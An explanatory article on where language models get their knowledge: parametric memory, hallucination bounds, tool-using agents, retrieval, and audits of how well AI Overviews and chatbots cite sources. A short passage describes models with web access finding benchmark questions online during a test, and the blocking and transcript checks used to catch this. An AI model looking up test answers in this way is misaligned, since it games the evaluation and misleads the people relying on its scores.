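# How retrieval, tools, code and images change what language models can know

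## What does a model trained only on text know, and where did it get it?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The earliest widely used models had text as their only source, so whatever they got right about chemistry or medieval history came from what people had written on those subjects. Most systems in use today can also search the web, run programs, take in images, and act and observe the result. Each addition changes what the system can come to know, how it comes to know it, and which errors are typical. The text-only model now serves mainly as a baseline, because nobody can tell what a search engine contributed to an answer without some idea of what the model would have produced unaided.

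The program works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, using a long chain of arithmetic on the tokens so far. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often many billions of them, are the model's weights. To generate text, the surrounding software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

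Training sets the weights. They start out random. The training procedure then runs the model over existing text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that really came next. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

loss = − Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

A next token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the sum. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If "Canberra" often follows "The capital of Australia is" in the text, the weights change to make "Canberra" more likely there, and the model can then produce the word without being given a document. The information stored in the weights this way is called the model's parametric memory.

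### Why predicting writers is not the same as being right

The training loss contains no term for truth. Suppose a corpus has a thousand sentences about the site of a battle, 700 naming one town and 300 naming another. The loss is smallest when the model gives the two towns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whichever town is correct. People who write down the boiling point of water mostly write it correctly, so a model that predicts their text well is mostly correct too. When a mistake is common, the same training reproduces it. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models with questions that invite common misconceptions, on the premise that the standard training objective does not reward a model for answering them correctly.

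Because true statements are consistent with one another, a model may favour them over equally common errors that are not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, models with 86 million weights gave the correct one 59 per cent, measured against every mistake the problem generator could have made. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct one got between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes this shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

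The evidence comes from tiny models trained on an artificial corpus, in a preprint by a single author, and the models did favor the correct answers over one false rule of a different design. Still, the result is roughly what the formula predicts. Training may reduce scattered errors, but models mostly learn consistent falsehoods, the kind that whole communities of writers share.

### Five inherited properties

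Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning something from what someone has said or written. People rely on it constantly, for example to know their own birthdays, but they can also observe the world directly. A text-only model has only testimony, so everything it has learned about the world is second-hand. It also learns incidental features of the texts themselves. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which Google adds to the pages it scans.

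Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the same starting point. On their view such systems track only how words follow one another and form no model of the world at all. Second-hand input alone does not get them there. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on text from before 1931. Given some sample Python programs and a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the matching decoder by turning a plus into a minus. Python is some sixty years younger than the training text. The feat is a small one, and Levine and colleagues stress that all the correct programs were one-liners or light edits of the samples. But a model can evidently get from text some things that no text states, at least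 where a rule connects them. (How far this extends to colours and other sensory matters, and whether any of it deserves the name of belief or knowledge, are separate disputes.)

A model's second-hand knowledge also stops at its training cutoff, the date after which its corpus contains no text, so it has no parametric memory of later events. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 and measuring the improbability it assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The improbability begins to rise around the cutoff and is higher overall for later events, whereas for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stays flat across the centuries. Some later text still got into the corpus, and TypewriterLM correctly described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the error to library records,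 which can date a journal by its first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter.

The knowledge cutoff is less clear in commercial models. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports three different cutoffs for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. The company states July 2024, the model's performance on questions about recent events indicates September 2023, and the model itself gives September 2021 when asked.

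Training on newer text does not necessarily erase what a model learned from older text. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that could report the reform. Yet when asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11 per cent of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question produced the new answer in up to 100 per cent of cases. The old provinces probably persist in undated answers because the models trained on decades of documents that use them and only a few months of documents that use the new ones.

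The model's knowledge is also mostly detached from its sources. Training keeps no record of which document changed which weight, so the model lacks provenance, the record of where a claim came from. It can still produce a citation, but it recalls the citation from its weights and can get it wrong, as with any other fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots, running GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout without web search, gave three different plausible titles, and all the titles and years were wrong.

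Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, did the same thing on a large scale. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and ran the 8,913 results through an automated check against bibliographic databases. The accuracy was very uneven, in a regular way:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of weights, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1; α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic size alone accounted for 60 per cent of the variance across 16 models from four families. Both enter as logarithms, so each tenfold increase in the number of published works moves a topic the same distance along the curve. A model that correctly cites the classics of a broad field may therefore invent most of its references on a topic with fewer than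 fifty published works.

The largest models seem to fail on rare facts only partly because those facts never made it into the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently framed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent. A model may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig, then fail when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Storage differed by a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, while recall often differed by more than 25. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, so these storage rates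 should not carry over to local newspapers or trade manuals.

A text-only model also cannot check an answer against the world while producing it, which is the limitation that tools most obviously address. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial chatbot, with no access to a clock, gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user objected, the chatbot apologised and retracted the answer, again without checking. The only check available is to compare a model's answers with each other. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the true date is in autumn). Such disagreement is a useful warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model will repeat a mistake that is common in its training text.

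### A floor under errors on rare facts

Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts because nothing else about a person helps to work out the date. They prove a lower bound on the errors that a base model, one trained only on next-token prediction, makes on such facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules.

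The intuition comes from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a population missing from a sample is about equal to the share of the sample made up of items that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about a fifth of any further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong.

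The theorem needs some strong assumptions. Each question has a single correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and there is only one way to write it. The training text contains correct answers and "I don't know", but no errors. Questions to the model arrive in the same proportions as in training. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

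where N is the number of training statements, s the share of them that are the sole mention of their fact, E the smallest number of wrong answers open to any question, and δ a measure of miscalibration.

If 20 per cent of facts appear only once in the training data, s = 0.20. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/E is about 0.005. With 100 million training statements the next term is about 0.015, and if δ is close to zero the floor is 18 per cent. With only one million statements the same term grows to 0.118 and the floor falls below 8 per cent. The rule that 20 per cent of facts seen once means at least 20 per cent errors therefore holds only for large corpora. Kalai and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated model can have an error rate of about s, so the floor cannot be much higher than that.

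The bound depends on δ, the gap between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/E and how often those same answers occur in the training distribution. This is narrower than calibration in general, which is agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. A model that returned "I don't know" for every person missing from its corpus would make no errors, but its δ would be around 0.20 and the bound would shrink to nothing. So the theorem does not make errors unavoidable, but it matters in practice because training that has run its course should leave δ small. Whenever δ differs from zero, scaling the probabilities of the high-probability answers up or down would lower the loss.

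Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that false statements rise roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples worsened calibration but in some cases halved the false statements. The theorem implies this trade-off between calibration and false statements.

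It is less clear how much the bound explains about real models. Real corpora contain errors and many phrasings of each fact, both of which should raise error rates. But few facts are as patternless as a birthday, and for a yes-or-no question E is 1, so this bound tells us nothing (Kalai and colleagues treat such questions separately). *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the result, from 2024, also becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it.

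### What training on human ratings changes

Before release, developers usually train the base model further, first on sample conversations and then on human ratings of its answers. The ratings shift its weights towards the kinds of answers people judge better. According to Kalai and colleagues, this reduces some errors copied from the corpus, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It can also damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so tuning a model to do well on them rewards guessing.

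None of this gives the model a source other than people. A rating is also testimony, often about how an answer reads. *The Polite Liar* cites a 2023 comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over physicians' replies for quality and empathy, but nobody separately assessed whether the replies were accurate.

Some of what a model learned from the corpus also survives the extra training unchanged. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In [year] there" and recorded whether the likelier next word was a past form such as "was" or a present or future one. Across 13 base models, the year at which the likelier form switched from past to present or future was on average ten months from the true training cutoff. An instruction naming a different current year changed the year that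 models stated in 94.6 per cent of cases, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7 per cent. Further training on conversations with shifted dates brought the verbs to the intended year in one model out of eight. A chatbot can therefore give the right year when asked but still choose verb tenses as if it were an earlier year.

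## What changes inside the system when it can search, call tools or see?

A language model connected to a search engine still only predicts the next token, but software can now add material to its text during a run. A model's context is everything it can read or see during one run, including the question, any documents and the results of earlier steps.

### One run, step by step

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, includes a question about an obscure drug, listed as DB11978 in the DrugBank database. The model must name the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency granted the drug orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases. A text-only model would probably have to guess.

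A model with a search tool might proceed as follows. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, puts the question in the context together with a description of the tool. The model then generates a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies a query, perhaps "DrugBank DB11978". The scaffold recognises the format, sends the query to the search engine, appends the results to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. If the results contain the drug's name, the model can generate a second call that combines the name with "orphan designation 2017". Once a date turns up, it can generate an answer instead of another call. (The correct answer is October.)

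A model that runs in a loop like this, acting, reading the result and acting again, is an agent. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, write the loop down for agents that analyse scientific data, and the notation fits other tools too:

oᵢ = Exec(uᵢ, E)

τ = (u₁, o₁, …, uₙ, oₙ)

a = π_θ(x, τ)

Here uᵢ is the model's i-th action, and E is the data the action runs on, which in the example is the pages the search engine can reach. Exec is the software that carries out the action, oᵢ is the observation it returns, and τ is the record of all actions and observations. The final answer a depends on the question x, on τ, and on the weights θ of the model π.

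E appears only inside Exec, so the data can affect the answer only through the observations. If the search engine returns the wrong pages, the right page can't affect the answer. The weights affect the answer directly, and they also affect every action, because the model generates the actions too. As Zhang and Li point out, we therefore can't tell from a correct answer alone how much the data contributed. A model that remembered "October" would give the same answer even after a useless search.

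Three papers developed the loop. *WebGPT* (2021) gave a model a browser for answering questions. *ReAct* (2022) alternated actions with written reasoning. In *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model learned when to call each tool and with what arguments from a handful of examples per tool.

ReAct counts written reasoning as an action, which *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) formally describes as a step that extends the context but affects nothing outside it. The step returns no observation, so whatever it adds must come from the weights or from material already in the context. It may still help, for instance by splitting the drug question into two lookups, but how much it helped in early systems is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains instead to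 the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task. That criticism applies to models that learned the method from examples in a prompt. Some recent models reason routinely, and users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cannot switch its reasoning off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That model takes in text and images but produces only text, so it can act on the outside world only when another program carries out what it writes.

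### Where new information ends up

An observation normally lasts only as long as the context that holds it. Reading about Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces in one conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so in the next conversation the model will probably still use the old provinces in addresses.

A scaffold can get around this by saving notes to a file and putting them into the context of later runs. The notes contain only what the model wrote down. If it misread a page and recorded the mistake as fact, the next run will include the mistake but not the page that would have exposed it.

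The weights change only when developers train the model further, whether on newer documents or on the results of the model's own actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. For as long as people use that model, information about events in June can reach it only through its context.

A model can also lose information during a run. Its context has a maximum length, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is a million tokens, and a long search can fill it. Some scaffolds therefore compact the context, replacing older material with a shorter version. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with tools on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the scaffold did this every 50,000 tokens. After compaction, the model no longer has the original page, so it can recover a detail missing from the shorter version only by looking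 it up again.

### What the weights still decide

In the drug example, the model had to generate the step of identifying the drug first, because the search engine could not. It learned to do this in training, along with how to word its queries. A search for "why rent control fails" returns different pages from a search for "effects of rent control", so a model that has learned one side's way of putting the question may find mostly that side's evidence.

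The model also relies on its weights to interpret a search result. An agency's page on a drug may give separate dates for the company's application, the committee's opinion and the decision, and the model needs some prior knowledge of such documents to pick the right date. It also has to decide when it has searched enough, unless it reaches a limit set by the developer first.

Cheng and colleagues gave all models the same search engine, Brave, and the same description of it, so their test gives some idea of how much these choices matter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged almost the same number of searches per question, 3.39 and 3.38, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.0 per cent. xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched more than either, averaging 4.74 times per question, and answered 67.3 per cent correctly. Since the tool was the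 same, the differences must come from the models, either from how they searched and read or from what they already knew.

### Five routes from a fact to an answer

An epistemic route is a causal path by which a fact about the world can reach a system's answer. Parametric memory is one, and tools and images add five more.

| Route | What connects it to the fact | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
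| Fresh testimony: search results, supplied documents | Somebody found out and wrote it down, and the text entered the context | The writer was wrong, the page is old, or it is about something else |
| Computation: running a program | Rules of arithmetic or logic, applied to the inputs | The program correctly processes wrong inputs or a wrong formula |
| Instrument reading: sensors, measuring devices | A physical process that varies with the quantity | Poor calibration, the wrong unit, the wrong target |
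| Perception: photographs, video | Light from the scene, which a camera records | The model misreads the image or supplies what such scenes usually contain |
| Intervention: changing something and observing the result | The effect of the change | Something else changed too, or the action did not do what it was supposed to |

Suppose a user asks how tall the tree outside their window is. A text-only model cannot see or measure that tree. If the user says it is a birch, the model can give the usual height of birches, but that figure comes from what people have written about other trees.

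With a search tool, the model might find the tree's height in a city register. The register entry is new testimony, and it is good evidence if the surveyor measured carefully, the tree has not grown much since, and the entry refers to this tree and not its neighbour.

Computation needs inputs. Suppose the user stands 20 metres from the trunk, sees the top at an angle of 35 degrees, and has eyes 1.6 metres above the ground. A program then returns 20 × tan 35° + 1.6, or about 15.6 metres. All the program's information about the tree comes from the user. If the user misjudged the distance and it was really 25 metres, the true height is 19.1 metres, and correct arithmetic will not reveal the mistake.

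A laser height meter connected to the system could measure a tree without anyone having to state its height. The reading physically depends on the tree, which is an advantage over a register that nobody has updated. But the beam may hit a branch in front of the tree, or the device may report feet when the model treats the number as metres.

The model can see the tree itself when a camera takes a picture and software converts it into input. It cannot tell the tree's height from its size in the picture, because a 15-metre tree 30 metres away looks as large as a 30-metre tree 60 metres away. It has to compare the tree with something of familiar size, such as a parked car, and it learned how big cars are from training.

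The system can improve on this by intervening. It asks the user (or directs a robot) to stand a two-metre pole against the trunk, then takes another picture. If the tree is 7.8 times as long as the pole in the image, it is about 15.6 metres tall. But if the pole stands some way in front of the trunk, it looks too long and the estimate is too low. Intervening is more useful for questions about causes, such as whether the tree is making the kitchen dark.

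A tool's name does not show which route it provides. The height in the city register may have been measured with a laser, but the model receives a record that somebody made, including any copying errors. A weather service may return this morning's thermometer reading and this afternoon's forecast in the same format.

### How much models differ on each route

A system's epistemic profile is what it can come to know, how it comes to know it, and what errors it typically makes. The FACTS Leaderboard measures parts of that profile separately. Google researchers built it with Kaggle, which runs the tests, and published it on 9 December 2025 with results for 15 models.

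The parametric test has 2,104 short questions, which the models answer without tools. One asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The answers all appear in Wikipedia, so the models probably saw them in training. The search test has 1,884 questions. Many need several lookups, such as one asking for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. In both tests, another model checks each response against a reference answer, and the score is the percentage correct, so declining to answer earns no credit.

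The image test has 1,522 questions about photographs, charts and other pictures. Human annotators listed the essential facts for each question. A judge model marks a response correct only if it covers those facts and does not contradict them, common knowledge or the image. In the grounding test, the model writes a longer answer using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Two judge models check whether the document supports every claim, and evasive answers count as wrong. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 3,513 public examples across all four tests, which leaves 860 for the grounding test, and there is also a private set.

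The table gives percentages for eight of the 15 models. The margins of error are about two points for the parametric and search tests and about three and a half points for most of the image scores.

| Model | Parametric | Search | Images | Grounding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
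| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 69.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 | 17.7 | 43.1 | 36.0 |

Across all 15 models, parametric scores ranged from 15.8 to 76.4, and search scores only from 60.0 to 83.8. GPT-5 mini, a small model, scored 47 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on the parametric test but four points above it on the search test. Some of the low parametric scores reflect caution. GPT-5 mini, for example, declined to answer 67.6 per cent of those questions and got about half of the others right. But even counting only the questions each model attempted, scores varied more without search (18.4 to 77.6) than with it (67.1 to 89.7).

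The difference between the two columns doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the tests contain different questions and Cheng and colleagues filtered both sets. For the parametric test, they kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer. This lowers the scores and widens the gaps between models. If every model answers the same half of a test correctly, removing that half doubles every difference between their scores. From the search test, they removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for two of the four groups of questions they also removed ones that a Gemini model could answer with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest search score, perhaps partly because the questions it knew were removed.

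Image scores were the lowest on average, at about 37 per cent against 40 for the parametric test, although seven of the 15 models did worse on the parametric test. The image scores measure more than how well models see. In one published example, a model correctly identified a Mexican locomotive but failed because it gave the wrong year of introduction, which it could not have learned from the picture.

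The grounding scores deserve the most suspicion. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the two judge models matched the human verdict 76 and 72 per cent of the time. People accepted about 79 per cent of those responses, so a judge that approved everything would have matched them more often. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose these judges because they did better than the alternatives when acceptances and rejections counted equally, but small differences between grounding scores mean little.

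Newer models have raised some of these figures. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 85.6 per cent on search and 78.9 on the parametric test. Recall without tools is still far from reliable. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the new model ranked first on AA-Omniscience, a test of recall and hallucination, with 54 points on a scale from −100 to +100.

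### The same questions with and without tools

A cleaner way to measure what tools contribute is to give one model the same questions twice, once with tools and once without. Developers often do this with *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8 per cent correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7 per cent when it could search the web, fetch pages and run code, so the tools removed a little under a fifth of its errors. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 gained more, rising from 42.7 per cent to 60.0 per cent, according to the company's own figures as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

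The two models were 14 points apart without tools and fewer than five points apart with them. This resembles the narrowing on the FACTS Leaderboard, but here filtering two different question sets cannot have caused it. Two models are weak evidence, though. Each company ran its own tests, and DeepSeek did not describe its tools in detail. A model that starts with a lower score also has more errors for the tools to correct. By November 2026 the best results were higher. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's figure of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

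A with-tools score also doesn't separate the testimony a model gets through search from the computation it does with code, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 7.9 points that Claude Mythos Preview gained. Some of the gain may come from longer work, since the run with tools could use up to three million tokens. The 7.9 points are also a net gain, which doesn't show any questions that the model got right without tools but wrong after searching.

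Finally, a model that can search the web can find the exam's questions online while taking it. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had another model read all the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if it evidently came from such a source. The problem seems minor, as far as these checks can detect it. When Anthropic (2026) improved its detection for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent.

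## What does retrieval add, and what does it still take on trust?

Retrieval means finding documents when a user asks a question and placing them in the model's context. It lets a chatbot answer questions about last week's events and gives the reader links to follow. By Google's count, its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, have brought retrieval to more than two billion people.

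### From a question to a passage

Before anyone asks a question, software has to build an index, a store of text arranged for fast searching. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes an index built from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers cut every article into 100-word passages, 21 million in all.

The system then needs a way to find the right passages. Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the question and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It finds a code such as "DB11978" easily, but it can miss a page on myocardial infarction when the question says "heart attack". Embedding search handles such cases better. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and a second encoder does the same for the question. Texts with related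 meanings tend to get similar lists. To compare two lists, the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, and the total determines how probable it is that the passage is the right one:

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here x is the question, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are their embeddings. If one passage's total is one point higher than another's, it gets about 2.7 times the probability.

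Neither embeddings nor keyword search works better on every task. The system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 44.0 per cent of a set of everyday questions put to Google when it used embeddings, and 31.8 per cent when it used keywords. Keywords did slightly better on a test of factual claims about named people and things.

The retriever ranks the passages and keeps the best few. Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question with each passage and reorders the list. Keeping several passages makes it more likely that at least one is relevant. For 71 per cent of the claims in the test of factual claims, the top passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence. For 90 per cent, at least one of the top ten passages did.

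Finally, the software joins each passage to the question, and the model generates an answer from the combined text. Lewis and colleagues write the whole process as

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

where y is the answer and the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to a passage. The second is the probability that the model produces the answer after reading that passage, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose the question is "Who is the President of Peru?" and the retriever keeps two passages, an up-to-date one with weight 0.7 and an old one with weight 0.3. If the model gives "Martín Vizcarra" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second, the total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

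Neither factor measures whether a passage is true. Training favoured passages that led to the reference answers, so the retriever may have learned something about reliability, but only as far as the training questions required it. Most chatbots today don't compute the sum and instead put several passages into the context together. The model's internal computation then determines how much each passage affects the answer, and no one can read off how much weight each one gets.

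### What a better index buys

The clearest gain from retrieval is more current information. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model about them with a Wikipedia index from each date. It named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the index from the other year, it got 12 per cent or fewer right. Nobody had retrained the model, so a new index can update a model's answers without further training. But the result also shows that the answers closely followed whatever text was in the index.

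Retrieval also helps with rare facts. A model may fail to recall a fact that appeared once in its training text, but a search engine can find it on a single page with the right query. That page can be in any language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) about false stories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunkings and summarised them for him.

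The third gain is provenance, since a person can read the retrieved passages. But the passages don't fully show where an answer came from. When the 2020 system wrote about Ernest Hemingway, it drew on a particular passage for the first word of each book title, then finished the title without depending on any passage, because the model had the titles in parametric memory. On the everyday questions, when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system still gave it 11.8 per cent of the time.

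### Searching more than once

A single search works badly for a question with many conditions. Popular Science gives the example of Chicago attractions that suit elderly tourists and cost less than ten dollars. Google's Gemini splits such a question into several smaller searches, a technique the company calls query fan-out, and combines the results.

A search agent uses the results of each search to decide the next, as when the model had to identify the drug before it could look up the date. It can find facts that no single query would, but an early mistake can affect every later step. If each of three lookups succeeds nine times in ten and the agent never notices a failure, the chain succeeds only about 73 per cent of the time. Agents can do better by searching again when results look wrong, but this doesn't catch wrong results that look right.

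More searching also means that the agent, rather than the user, chooses what to read. The user usually sees only the pages cited in the finished answer, not the other results that a list of links would have shown.

### Do the cited pages support the answers?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested whether the pages cited in those overviews support their claims. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they sent Google 55,393 trending queries and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0 per cent lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4 per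 cent.

Popular Science reports the figure as 11 per cent of results, which makes the overviews sound better than they are. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, and 58.1 per cent of overviews had at least one claim that the cited pages did not support.

The true rate could be lower than 11 per cent. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts from social media and video sites, which overviews often cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5.3 per cent would remain. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote the overview and when the researchers fetched the page. But the rate could also be higher. Two human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's verdicts, but both errors were among the 40 verdicts of support. Forty verdicts are too few to tell how many unsupported claims the model accepted.

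*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found much worse results for health questions. The researchers put 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a test set with grading criteria written by physicians, to Google in September 2026. Of the 12,175 cited statements that the classifier HallOumi could check, it classified 47.1 per cent as supported. The researchers also judged 100 statements themselves, found the classifier too strict, and corrected the estimate to 56.7 per cent, plus or minus roughly 12 points. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

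For the same product and subject, Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8 per cent of claims, though from only 74 health overviews. Some of the gap probably comes from the questions, which averaged 44 words in the later audit and were mostly short search phrases in the earlier one. The standards also differed. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, even if the page backed the claim only in broader terms. Agnoli and colleagues checked statements against the citations attached to them, which is closer to what a reader does when clicking the link next to a sentence.

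Neither audit gave the same task to human writers, so these figures don't show whether Google's system cites sources less accurately than a hurried journalist would. Readers seldom check the sources, which matters more in practice. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 per cent.

Health answers with better citations were not more accurate, either. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria, and the scores had almost no correlation with the share of supported statements (0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini may answer largely from its weights, or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Errors by the two automatic graders would also hide a weak relationship. Separating these possibilities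 would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

### Tests against known falsehoods

A page that supports an answer may itself be wrong, so other audits start from claims that people have already checked. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported one such audit in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it. They graded the answers themselves and counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so the count does not give an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a developer channel. OpenAI also objected to the channel and added that many prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the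 images themselves. These objections are fair if the count is used to measure what ordinary users see.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a smaller test in July 2026 that did have a baseline. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's journalists graded the answers and found that six chatbots with web access correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search, which NPR counted as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story. AI summaries on search pages did worse than the links.

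With only 30 questions, the ranking of individual products means little. The baseline is also a page of links rather than a person who has read them. Still, many of the events were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so the correct answers are decent evidence that retrieval helps.

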